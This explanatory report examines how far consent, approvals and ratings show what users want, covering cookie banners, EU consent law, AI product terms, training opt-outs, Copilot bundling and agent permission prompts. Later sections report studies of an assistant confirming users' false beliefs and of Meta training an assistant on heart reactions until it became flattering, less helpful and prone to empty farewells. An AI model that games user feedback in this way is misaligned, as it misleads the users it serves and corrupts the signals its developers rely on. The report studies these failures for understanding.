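The prompt that fewer people accepted increased by 9.2 percentage points the share who wrongly thought that agreeing would give the company their location. Some of those who refused may have been objecting to something the company had not asked for. The two prompts also describe different practices, since one mentions tracking and the other personalised advertising. Part of the gap in acceptance may reflect what people thought they were agreeing to, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of wording and layout.

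Two of the researchers worked for Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and had objected to Apple's rules. The survey's choices were also hypothetical. Google's lobbying paper cites a refusal rate of about 78% for the real tracking prompt, so about 22% of people agree to it, compared with 13% in the survey.

Google concludes instead from the same study that people refuse when a request comes from a central system rather than a website they trust. It points out that even Apple's friendlier prompt reached only 25% acceptance, compared with about 70% for banners on European websites. But Apple's tracking prompt appears separately in each app and names that app. It also offers a free option to refuse next to the option to agree, which many websites do not. The gap could therefore show that people accept tracking less often when they can easily refuse it.

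The share of people who agree nearly doubles from one prompt to the other, so neither figure reliably measures how many iPhone users want personalised advertising. However, at least three-quarters of the people shown each prompt refused. A developer can be more confident in a conclusion like this, which holds when the wording changes, than in a percentage from a single screen.

### When refusing means being left out

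When people use a product together, each person's alternative to accepting it depends on what everyone else does as well as on what the company offers. A student may value a social network mainly because classmates arrange their social lives there. If everyone else left, the student would lose much less by leaving too.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured how the value students place on TikTok and Instagram changes when their peers leave too. The study involved more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while others stayed. They then stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university, themselves included, to deactivate their accounts.

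Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if they were the only ones leaving. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. By their own valuations, about 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if nobody had used the product.

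An average TikTok user who keeps the app is $59 better off than if they left on their own, so keeping it is the sensible choice. But they are $28 worse off than if everyone had left. Being the only one to leave is therefore $87 worse than a month in which nobody is on the app. TikTok's popularity makes the alternative to using it very poor. An analyst who saw only that users demand $59 to leave would conclude that they benefit from the app, and would miss that many wish it did not exist.

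The study has several limitations. College students may care more than other people about being left out, and a four-week break is different from losing a platform for good. The plan covered students at the same university, so participants' friends elsewhere could have stayed online. Some students may have been willing to pay for their classmates' sake rather than their own, because they thought their classmates spent too much time on the app. More than a third of TikTok users did not prefer a world without it. The results show that people can use a product willingly and regularly while wishing it would go away, but they do not settle whether anyone should restrict these platforms.

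An AI product could create a similar trap if colleagues wrote faster with an assistant and managers came to expect that pace from everyone. Letting each worker freely turn the assistant off would not show whether they wanted it in the office, because a worwho turned it off alone would fall behind. A developer would also have to ask workers what they would prefer if the same choice applied to everyone.

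noyb argues that such network effects play no role in consent to tracking, because recipe and weather sites have consent rates of 99% too. Those rates do show that a fee is enough to produce nearly universal acceptance. But once almost everyone accepts, a second cause has no room to show up in the figures. On a social network, someone who objects to both the fee and the tracking also loses more by leaving than a reader who can find another recipe.

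### What European law counts as a free choice

American courts usually enforce standard terms unless something is seriously wrong with them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter when a company relies on consent to use personal data, and its legal test takes the quality of the alternatives into account. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Recital 42, part of the regulation's introduction, says consent is not free if a person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

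These rules do not apply where a company relies on "legitimate interests" instead, as Google does when it uses chats to improve its models. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not rely on this basis for personalised advertising and needed consent. It said users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service does not need, without giving up the service altogether. Meta should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A company's dominant position can leave users without a real choice, so it is relevant to whether their consent is valid, but it does not automatically make that consent invalid.

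The court did not define an appropriate fee, and Meta began charging European users who refused tracking later that year. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that large platforms generally could not obtain valid consent by offering only tracking or a fee. It suggested adding a free option with advertising but no tracking, similar to the one in the Austrian experiment. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its two-option model under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. That law requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse. In December, the Commission announced that Meta would let EU users choose to share less data and see less personalised advertising from January 2026.

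In 2018, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* became the first prominent European publisher to charge readers who refused tracking. Austria's data protection authority dismissed an early complaint. According to Inside Privacy's *Austrian data protection authority validates paid subscription model as a viable alternative*, the authority reasoned that requiring consent to be voluntary could not force media companies to provide their services for free.

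In 2023, the authority nevertheless found the newspaper's banner unlawful because readers had to accept or reject every use of their data together. It objected to this bundling, not to the fee of €9.90 a month. *Der Standard* appealed, arguing that a pay-or-consent system could not work if readers could choose each purpose separately, since it needed both tracking and statistics to sell advertising, as Euronews (2025) reported. In August 2025, an Austrian court sided with the authority, and noyb expected a further appeal. The banner gave readers no way to accept visitor statistics but refuse targeted advertising, so the newspaper could not tell from their choices who would have preferred that.

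noyb thinks that charging for refusal should be illegal for every kind of company. Regulators already object when a website hides the "Reject" button behind one extra click, and noyb asks why they should tolerate a payment and a subscription, which are much bigger obstacles. Publishers can answer that a hidden button serves no purpose except to discourage refusal, whereas a fee can replace income that the publisher really loses. This is a good argument for a fee of a few cents. It is harder to use in defence of one that is more than ten times what the publisher earns from tracking an average user.

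*When the Abyss Looks Back*, a study of cookie banners published in March 2026, calls fees for opting out a "legal grey area" and notes the lack of clear guidelines. It reports that most regulators and scholars think paying to opt out conflicts with freely given consent. But according to Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues, the Austrian, Danish, French and German authorities have all signalled that they accept the practice if the price is reasonable.

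In November 2025, the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that users be able to refuse tracking with a single click and that websites not ask again for six months after a refusal. The limit would matter because repeated requests make acceptance weaker evidence of what users want. Suppose someone who doesn't want tracking has a one-in-ten chance of giving in or clicking the wrong button each time, and the chances are independent. Ten requests will produce at least one acceptance 65% of the time, so a website that keeps asking until it gets a yes would record most of these visitors as having consented.

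The proposal would also let people set their preferences once in their browser, which would pass them on to websites automatically. Google objects that browsers cannot give people enough information about millions of different sites. It cites a French survey in which 69% of people said they did not make the same privacy choices across all services. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, cites evidence that people would be better off with general settings, which they could choose when not in the middle of something else. But it notes that the proposal makes a large exception for news organisations, which could ignore the browser's signal and keep showing their own banners.

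## What do people accept when they sign up for an AI product?

Someone who signs up for an AI writing tool may also give the company a permanent licence to use their work, promise to cover its costs in a copyright dispute, and let it change the agreement later. Newman and Sawicki counted how often such terms appear in the contracts for 86 products (*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, 2026).

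### What the terms of 86 products contain

Law professors Newman and Sawicki combined the venture capital firm a16z's list of the 50 generative AI websites with the most monthly visits and the law firm Jayaram Law's list of products its clients wanted to follow. From the resulting 101 products, they dropped one that had shut down, eight mostly because they lacked usable public terms or relied on private contracts, and six that raised different copyright questions. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two of them examined each set.

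| What the terms include | Products (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One party can change the terms without the other's agreement | 83 | 96.5% |
| The user must cover the provider's losses from certain legal claims | 75 | 87.2% |
| The user gives the provider a licence to material they submit | 73 | 84.9% |
| The user gives up claims for negligence | 73 | 84.9% |
| Earlier promises and statements don't count | 58 | 67.4% |
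| Disputes go to arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
| The provider covers some copyright claims against the user over outputs | 2 | 2.3% |

These figures give every product equal weight, so ChatGPT counts as much as a small tool for cleaning up photographs. The share of users who have accepted each term could be quite different from the share of products that include it. Some companies will also have changed their terms since 2025.

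A provider needs a licence because an online AI system copies whatever users submit, and copying without permission can infringe copyright. But many of the 73 licences are much broader than that requires. Newman and Sawicki found that 52.1% are irrevocable and 45.2% are perpetual. Only five restrict the provider to serving the user who submitted the material, while 32 either cover any business purpose or set no limit. A novelist who accepts the terms to have a chapter's grammar checked wants the system to copy the chapter, but probably doesn't want the company to use it in unrelated products, which the terms may also allow.

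An irrevocable licence also stays in place whatever users come to think of it. If users could withdraw permission, the company would get some evidence of what they want from those who still kept it in place after a year of experience.

Users carry most of the risk of copyright claims. In 36 products, they promise that their use won't infringe anyone's intellectual property. They can hardly know this, since an image generator may produce something close to a protected picture that the user has never seen. If a copyright owner sues the provider, the terms may require the user to pay. Only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot offer users any protection against copyright claims. Most users will never face such a claim, and ignoring the clause may be sensible for them. But even a user who reads it can't easily work out what it might cost, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would take on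 the risk if they understood its size.

Some findings favour users. About two-thirds of the products leave users any copyright in the output. Arbitration clauses are less common than in a wider sample of online terms, where 66% of contracts had one. Newman and Sawicki use 51% for AI products in this comparison, although their main count gives 54.7%. Of the 47 AI products with arbitration clauses, 36 still let users take some disputes to court, most often a small claims court. Among products whose terms say who pays for resolving a dispute, only one expressly puts the costs on users.

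OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. Opting out clearly shows that a user objects to arbitration, but users may fail to opt out because they have never heard of the option.

The terms of Janitor AI, a chatbot site, send disputes to the courts of "Netherlands County", California, which does not exist. Newman and Sawicki suspect that an AI tool may have written the terms. Everyone who accepted them agreed to a clause that neither side can have wanted. The students in the NameDrop experiment similarly agreed to give up their first-born children.

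### When every rival has the same terms

Acceptance of a term is weaker evidence that users don't mind it when most companies use that term, because users can't avoid it by switching products. Suppose an assistant is worth $30 a month more than its price to a user, and a close rival is worth $25 more than its price. If only the first assistant has the training term, the user will accept it only if avoiding the term is worth $5 a month or less to them, so their acceptance is fairly informative. If both assistants have the term and the only alternative is to go without one, the user will accept it even if avoiding it is worth almost $30 a month.

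Suppose one assistant is worth $30 to a user after its price, a rival is worth $25, and the first assistant adds a term the user dislikes. If the rival doesn't have the term, the user will switch if the term costs them more than $5, so staying shows that it costs them no more than that. If the rival adopts the same term, switching no longer avoids it, and the user will stay unless it costs them more than $30, when they would rather use neither. Their acceptance now shows only that the cost is no more than $30, although their opinion of the term hasn't changed. A company that points to its rivals' terms to show that a clause is normal is therefore also giving a reason to treat its users' acceptance as weak evidence of what they think of the clause.

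A few companies offer different terms to different customers. Luma, which makes an AI video generator, takes a broad licence to free users' material and a narrower one to paying users' material. Veed, a video editor, can use free users' material for any business purpose but paying customers' material only to provide the service. These offers resemble the earlier idea of selling a product with and without a term. However, a paid plan usually has other advantages, so a customer who upgrades may want longer videos and have no opinion about licences.

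### Agreeing to a document that can change

Of the 83 contracts that allow one-sided changes, 76 expressly give that power to the provider alone. Newman and Sawicki found that 47 allow changes without meaningful notice. The video tool Vidnoz reserves the right to update its terms "without prior notice", and some other companies simply change the date at the top of the page. American courts usually enforce clauses that let one side change a contract, especially clauses that require some notice.

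Suppose a company adds a clause to its terms in June that lets staff read users' chats, and 700 of its 1,000 users signed up before then. The company can truthfully report that all 1,000 accepted its terms. But those 700 accepted a version without the clause, so their acceptance is not evidence of whether they want staff to read their chats. The other 300 accepted a version with the clause, but at the reading rates found among software shoppers, probably none of them opened the document.

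A company can reasonably treat continued use as evidence that people accept a new version of its product if they know what changed and can easily leave. A user who hasn't heard about the change behaves the same way whether they would welcome it or hate it.

A company might say that users accepted its power to change the terms, as well as the original terms. This resembles Llewellyn's blanket assent, and there is a practical case for it because laws and products change and a company can't negotiate each amendment with millions of people. Some changes also benefit users. But users' willingness to let the company update its terms doesn't show that they endorse any particular update. To find out, the company would have to record which version each user saw and ask again about important changes.

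In 58 of the 86 products, the terms exclude earlier promises from the agreement. A user might choose an assistant because a salesperson said the company would never use its customers' documents for other purposes. Signing up is then evidence that the user liked that promise, even though it isn't part of the contract they signed.

### Consent to training on conversations

Anthropic did ask its users again when it changed its terms in August 2025. They could keep using Claude if they refused to let Anthropic train models on their chats. The choice therefore resembled the free switch in the earlier example, but the switch was already set to allow training.

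*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes to online terms, reports that Anthropic began using chats for training unless users turned a setting off. Previously, it used them only if users had turned the setting on. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, published by India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), describes the pop-up that existing users saw. It had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Users who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to both the new terms and training. Pressing "Not now" postponed the decision until the deadline.

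Users lost very little by refusing. Anthropic kept their data for a shorter time if they said no, which many would have seen as an advantage. They could change their minds later in the privacy settings, and they could keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it. The main drawback of accepting by mistake was that users could not withdraw data Anthropic had already used, even if they turned the setting off later.

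Acceptance is better evidence of what users want when they lose little by refusing, but having the switch on by default weakens that evidence. In the German cookie experiment, visitors accepted far more often when the boxes were already ticked. The default may have had a much smaller effect on Claude's users, since people probably care more about their chats than about a shop's cookies. Still, some of those who left the switch on will have overlooked it.

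Anthropic could narrow its estimate of how many users wanted training turned on by comparing its two defaults. The share who had turned it on under the old default is a rough minimum, because they had to act. The share who left it on under the new default is a rough maximum, because most people who objected and noticed the switch would have turned it off. If these shares were 10% and 80%, the company would know little about the users in between. It could have learned more by showing "Allow" and "Don't allow" as equal buttons with neither selected. This would have added hardly any work for existing users, who already had to decide by the deadline.

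Barlow found that users give up more by refusing training with Google's Gemini than with ChatGPT, because Gemini users also lose their saved conversations. If 20% of users refused at each company, more of the remaining 80% at Google than at OpenAI might be people who objected but wanted to keep their history.

Anthropic's new consumer terms did not apply to businesses, governments, schools or developers who use Claude under its commercial terms. Someone who uses Claude both at work and at home could therefore have to make the choice only at home. Because the terms are separate, careful business customers also do little to protect consumers.

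Even a user who turns training off doesn't control everything that happens to their data. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may still process some content after a user opts out. Anthropic's five-year retention period also applies to feedback users submit on Claude's answers. A person who gives an answer a thumbs-up probably isn't thinking about how long the company will keep their feedback.

### AI features in products people already use

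People can also get an AI product without signing up for one. Microsoft added Copilot to existing subscriptions at no extra charge, then moved subscribers to a more expensive plan at renewal. In Britain, the annual personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot, and the Classic plan without it costs £59.99, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

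When a subscriber knows about both plans and chooses the one with Copilot, their choice shows that Copilot is worth at least £25 a year to them. The choice is much weaker evidence if they think the only alternative is to cancel. Suppose a subscriber who doesn't know about the Classic plan values Word, Excel and the rest at £200 a year and would pay £20 to be rid of Copilot. They renew at £84.99 because that leaves them about £95 better off than cancelling, but the Classic plan would have left them another £45 better off.

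The Australian case depends on what subscribers knew. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled them, based on two emails and a blog post. One example email, sent a week before renewal, said that Microsoft would charge A$159 unless the customer cancelled. The regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that many people find the Office apps essential and have few substitutes for them. The earlier inequality implies that such people would put up with a feature they strongly disliked.

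If the ACCC is right that subscribers could find the Classic plan only by starting to cancel, the offer reached mainly people who were prepared to leave, so the number who took it would greatly understate how many wanted it. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plan so that more customers would pay for Copilot. If so, the number who paid depends partly on how well Microsoft hid the alternative.

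After the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers and offered refunds to those who switched to Classic, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The offer gave subscribers a better choice, and those who took it clearly preferred to save the money. Subscribers who kept Copilot may have valued it or may have ignored the message.

Subscription Insider reported that the court had not ruled on the allegations by late July 2026. Italy's competition authority opened its own investigation in June, partly to examine whether moving subscribers to a more expensive plan by default limited their choice. In Britain, the CMA plans to gather evidence until December, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* (2026).

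Companies may also cite the number of people who use an AI feature as a sign of demand. When users can't switch the feature off, that number depends heavily on what the company counts as use. For example, an office program might have 1,000 subscribers, of whom 150 want an AI summary tool. The table shows three ways to count the tool's users, with invented but plausible figures.

| What counts as use | Subscribers who want the tool | Other subscribers | Total "users" | Likelihood ratio | Share of "users" who want it |
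|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary appears automatically | 150 of 150 | 850 of 850 | 1,000 | 1 | 15% |
| The subscriber presses "Summarise" at least once | 140 of 150 | 340 of 850 | 480 | 2.3 | 29% |
| The subscriber presses it every week for three months | 120 of 150 | 34 of 850 | 154 | 20 | 78% |

The first count is the largest, but it is no evidence of demand because the summary appears for everybody. The second includes people who were curious or pressed the wrong button. The third is good evidence of demand, although it is less than a sixth of the first.

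Repeated use is weaker evidence that people want an AI feature if the company has removed the old way of doing the same thing. If an AI search box replaces the ordinary one, people will use it every week because they need to find their files. An off switch would make their use more informative, but only if they could find the switch and it brought the old search back.

### Accepting a risk of unknown size

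People who share data with an AI product rarely know how likely it is to leak. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects what people accept. In an online experiment, 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar). To get the personalised basket, they had to share three facts about themselves. These might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase.

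Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Each group had a neutral counterpart that shared the same kind of personal data but faced no leak. Instead, the neutral groups faced a lottery with the same probability of a 30-coin surcharge, so the researchers could separate worry about privacy from worry about money.

| Chance of losing 30 coins | Neutral lottery | Leak of preferences, such as attitudes to risk | Leak of age, gender and income range |
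|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 30% | About 50% adopted | About 50% | About 50% |
| Between 10% and 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

The threat of a data leak made participants less likely to choose personalisation when they knew only a range for the risk, but made no measurable difference when they knew the exact risk. Giving only a range did not reduce adoption in the neutral group, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the drop. The difference between the two kinds of data was too small for the researchers to be confident that it was real.

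Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague risks may make people pessimistic, so that even a mild dislike of leaks is enough to put them off. Their model shows how this could work. Let *p* be the chance of a leak that a participant has in mind, and let *c* be how many coins they would give up to avoid the worry and sense of betrayal. If they otherwise care only about their average payoff, they choose personalisation when

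35 − 30*p* − *c* ≥ 20, or equivalently *c* ≤ 15 − 30*p*.

If people imagine a 30% risk of a leak, they accept if *c* is at most 6 coins. If they imagine a 50% risk, they accept only if they don't mind leaks at all. Someone with a *c* of 4 would accept at 30% and refuse at 40%, even though their feelings about privacy hadn't changed. So an observer who doesn't know what risk people have in mind can't tell from their choices how much they care about privacy.

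Most AI products give users no figure for the risk of a leak, a case the experiment didn't test. Adoption might fall further, because users could imagine a risk above 50%, or it might rise, because users who see no mention of a leak may not think about one. Erlei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people placed less value on their personal information when they were unsure who would receive it and how it might be used. An unstated risk can therefore make both acceptance and refusal harder to interpret, because people who refuse may object to a risk that the company could show to be small, and people who accept may be assuming there is none.

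Participants who accepted the risk could also still care about it. The researchers let participants bid for a label that guaranteed no leak or surcharge in a second round. Those who had chosen personalisation bid an average of 17.7 coins, compared with 13.6 among those who had refused it. These averages include the neutral groups, so the bids partly reflect a wish to avoid losing money. The average bid among those who had chosen personalisation also should not have exceeded the 15 coins it added to the basket's value, so some of them may have misunderstood the bidding. But a company would have been wrong about many of these participants if it had taken their acceptance of the risk to mean that they didn't care about leaks.

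In the second round, participants whose data had leaked, or who had lost the lottery, were much more likely than the others to choose personalisation. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may get used to leaks or resign themselves to them. A simpler possible explanation is that these participants had already been willing to take the risk, since only people who had chosen personalisation in the first round could suffer a leak or surcharge.

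## What do approvals and ratings show, and what happens when AI is trained on them?

After signing up for an AI product, people approve actions that the assistant proposes and rate the answers it gives. Each approval or rating concerns a single action or conversation, so it could be much better evidence of what users want than agreement to a long contract. But a user may approve an action without reading it, or rate an answer before finding out whether it was any good.

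### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users to approve a command before it runs on their computer, or a plan before it starts a whole task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Both figures come from the same product, so they don't just reflect how agreeable its users are.

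Anthropic also tested whether people read the prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

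An approval under these conditions is very weak evidence that a command is harmless. Even if testers approved every harmless command, an approval would be only 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16, times as likely for a harmless command as for the dangerous one. After 50 prompts, this maximum ratio was about 1.05. These ratios are close to those for the social network that asked students for their first-born children.

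Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to stop showing most of these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that they work badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start, which could explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

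### Inattention or routine requests?

A user who reads every prompt carefully could still approve 97% of them, if 97 of every 100 are requests for routine steps, such as running tests on code the user asked for.

Suppose users would object to a share *q* of the requests if they read them, notice and refuse a share *a* of those, and refuse nothing else. The refusal rate is then *a* × *q*, which has to equal 3%. The table shows three combinations of *a* and *q* that give this rate.

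| Share of objectionable requests that users catch (*a*) | Share of all requests that are objectionable (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 13.6%, as in the test | 22% |

The last row seems unlikely, since Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. Real users therefore probably catch more than the testers did, or refuse some commands for other reasons, such as having changed their minds. Even so, the test makes the first row hard to believe. Most of the requests users approved probably deserved approval, but users probably also approved many they would have refused after reading them.

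Part of the gap in approval rates between prompts and plans would remain even if users read everything. A task can usually be done in several reasonable ways, so a user may prefer a different plan, or reject one just to have it changed. Once the user has settled on a plan, they have reason to object to fewer of its steps.

Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and displays of edited text give users the most information, while the most common prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

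Approvals are even harder to interpret when users can choose to stop being asked. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. A developer might take "Always Allow" as the strongest approval of an action, but for these users it mostly meant they didn't want to see the prompt again.

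For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent's work depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how much time they had. Someone might therefore approve a command before a deadline that they would refuse if they had more time. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

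The advice matters because researchers are already building systems that learn from such decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. Suppose a simpler tool stops asking about a type of command once the user has approved it five times in a row. A user who refuses unwanted commands only 5% of the time, as the testers did late in their sessions, has a 77% chance of approving five in a row. The tool would then run commands of that type without asking, because of five approvals the user gave out of habit.

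### Do experienced reviewers trust more or look less?

People also become more willing to approve AI-written code over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
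|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Average comments on specific lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, people mostly commented without approving the change or asking for corrections. Even the latest approval rate is far below the 97% for permission prompts. Reviewers see the finished change and decide whether it should go into a shared project, so they have both the information to judge it and a reason to check it.

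Approvals could have risen because the agents earned more trust, because reviewers were overloaded, or because reviewers had stopped looking closely. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI's changes did not get smaller, so size doesn't explain the rise either. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also wrote fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had only gained confidence in the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

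That argument is weakened because the number of comments depends on the quality of the code as well as the reviewer's effort. Reviewers comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, so the code they reviewed could still have improved.

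The time reviewers took is also inconclusive. The median delay between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Most of this delay was probably waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

A developer tracking an agent's progress by its approval rate would see that rate rise by half whichever explanation was right. To tell the explanations apart, the developer would need to know how many faults reviewers had missed, as Anthropic could with the command it planted.

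### Ratings before and after the consequences

A rating seems to express an opinion more directly than an approval does, because nobody has to rate an answer to continue working. But the opinion depends on what the user knows at the time.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could undermine a user's judgment in one of three ways. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as a user's suspicion that colleagues are part of a conspiracy. It might make a moral judgment for the user, for example by declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over a personal decision by writing a message that the user sends word for word.

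Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in 0.048%, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

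To see how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the average for all rated conversations.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average for all three |
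| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last two groups partly result from how the study identified those groups. It used expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted, as one of the main signs that a user had acted against their own values, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly. The study also compared different conversations, so it doesn't show the same people changing their minds. Still, the pattern fits the explanation that users like receiving a confident, ready-made message and see its faults only after sending it.

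If few users return to report regret, ratings will miss most of it. Suppose 100 users give a drafted message a thumbs-up, 40 of them later regret sending it, and four of those 40 return to the chat and leave a thumbs-down on a new answer. The developer's records contain 100 positive ratings and four negative ones, an approval rate of 96%, although only 60 users are still glad they sent the message.

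A rating given after the consequences of a conversation can correct an earlier one only if the user has discovered the problem. Users who had come to believe something false continued to rate their conversations favourably, presumably because they thought Claude had told them the truth.

Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and Anthropic, where two of the study's authors worked at the time, notes that people are more likely to rate exchanges that were especially good or bad. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the high ratings are not always a mistake. Users usually asked for these judgments and scripts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. Endorsement requires understanding what one has accepted, so someone who knows that Claude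 can be wrong about their partner and still wants a firm opinion may endorse what they get, while someone who takes the opinion for fact does not.

### What happened when Meta trained on heart reactions

Developers who use ratings to measure satisfaction may draw the wrong conclusion, and if they train on those ratings, the mistake can change the product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn more heart reactions.

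Researchers wanted to learn from users directly because standard training relies on paid experts following guidelines, and experts may not want what ordinary users want. Users of Meta AI can press and hold on a message to add a heart, which is plainly positive feedback. They add hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta has enough users for this to provide sufficient training data.

Hearts were also linked to whether people kept using the assistant. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active one to two weeks later, allowing for differences such as how many prompts they had written. Users whose rate of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. An 8% increase in the odds is small. It would raise a 50% chance of staying to about 52%.

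The link between hearts and retention doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Someone who already likes the assistant is more likely to leave a heart and to come back. Staying is also a form of acceptance, and it may reflect habit or a lack of good alternatives as well as endorsement.

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict hearts. They used a million examples, each with a recent stretch of conversation, the assistant's reply and a label showing whether the reply got a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers added extra examples of replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or never leaves hearts.

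The reward model could predict hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when Meta tried those versions on real users. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and many of the replies it scored highly were warm farewells.

Finally, the researchers used the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant wrote several replies to each prompt, and training favoured those with the best scores. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers compared a version that gave hearts no weight with versions that weighted them at 0.1 and 0.3, and tested each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

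| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With the higher weight, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users left about 280 more hearts per million replies, but everyone who got that version received less helpful answers, including the great majority who never left a heart.

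The replies also became more cheerful, and some ended conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart when saying goodbye, so replies containing "bye" had received hearts about twice as often as the average reply. Training made such replies more common. The version with the higher weight sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated farewells, and Han and colleagues give the example "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

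The farewells were easy to spot but explain little of the increase. If a reply with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% increase must have come from less obvious changes, such as the warmer tone. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be part of what users want. A developer who removed the farewells would still not know how much of the remaining gain came from better conversations.

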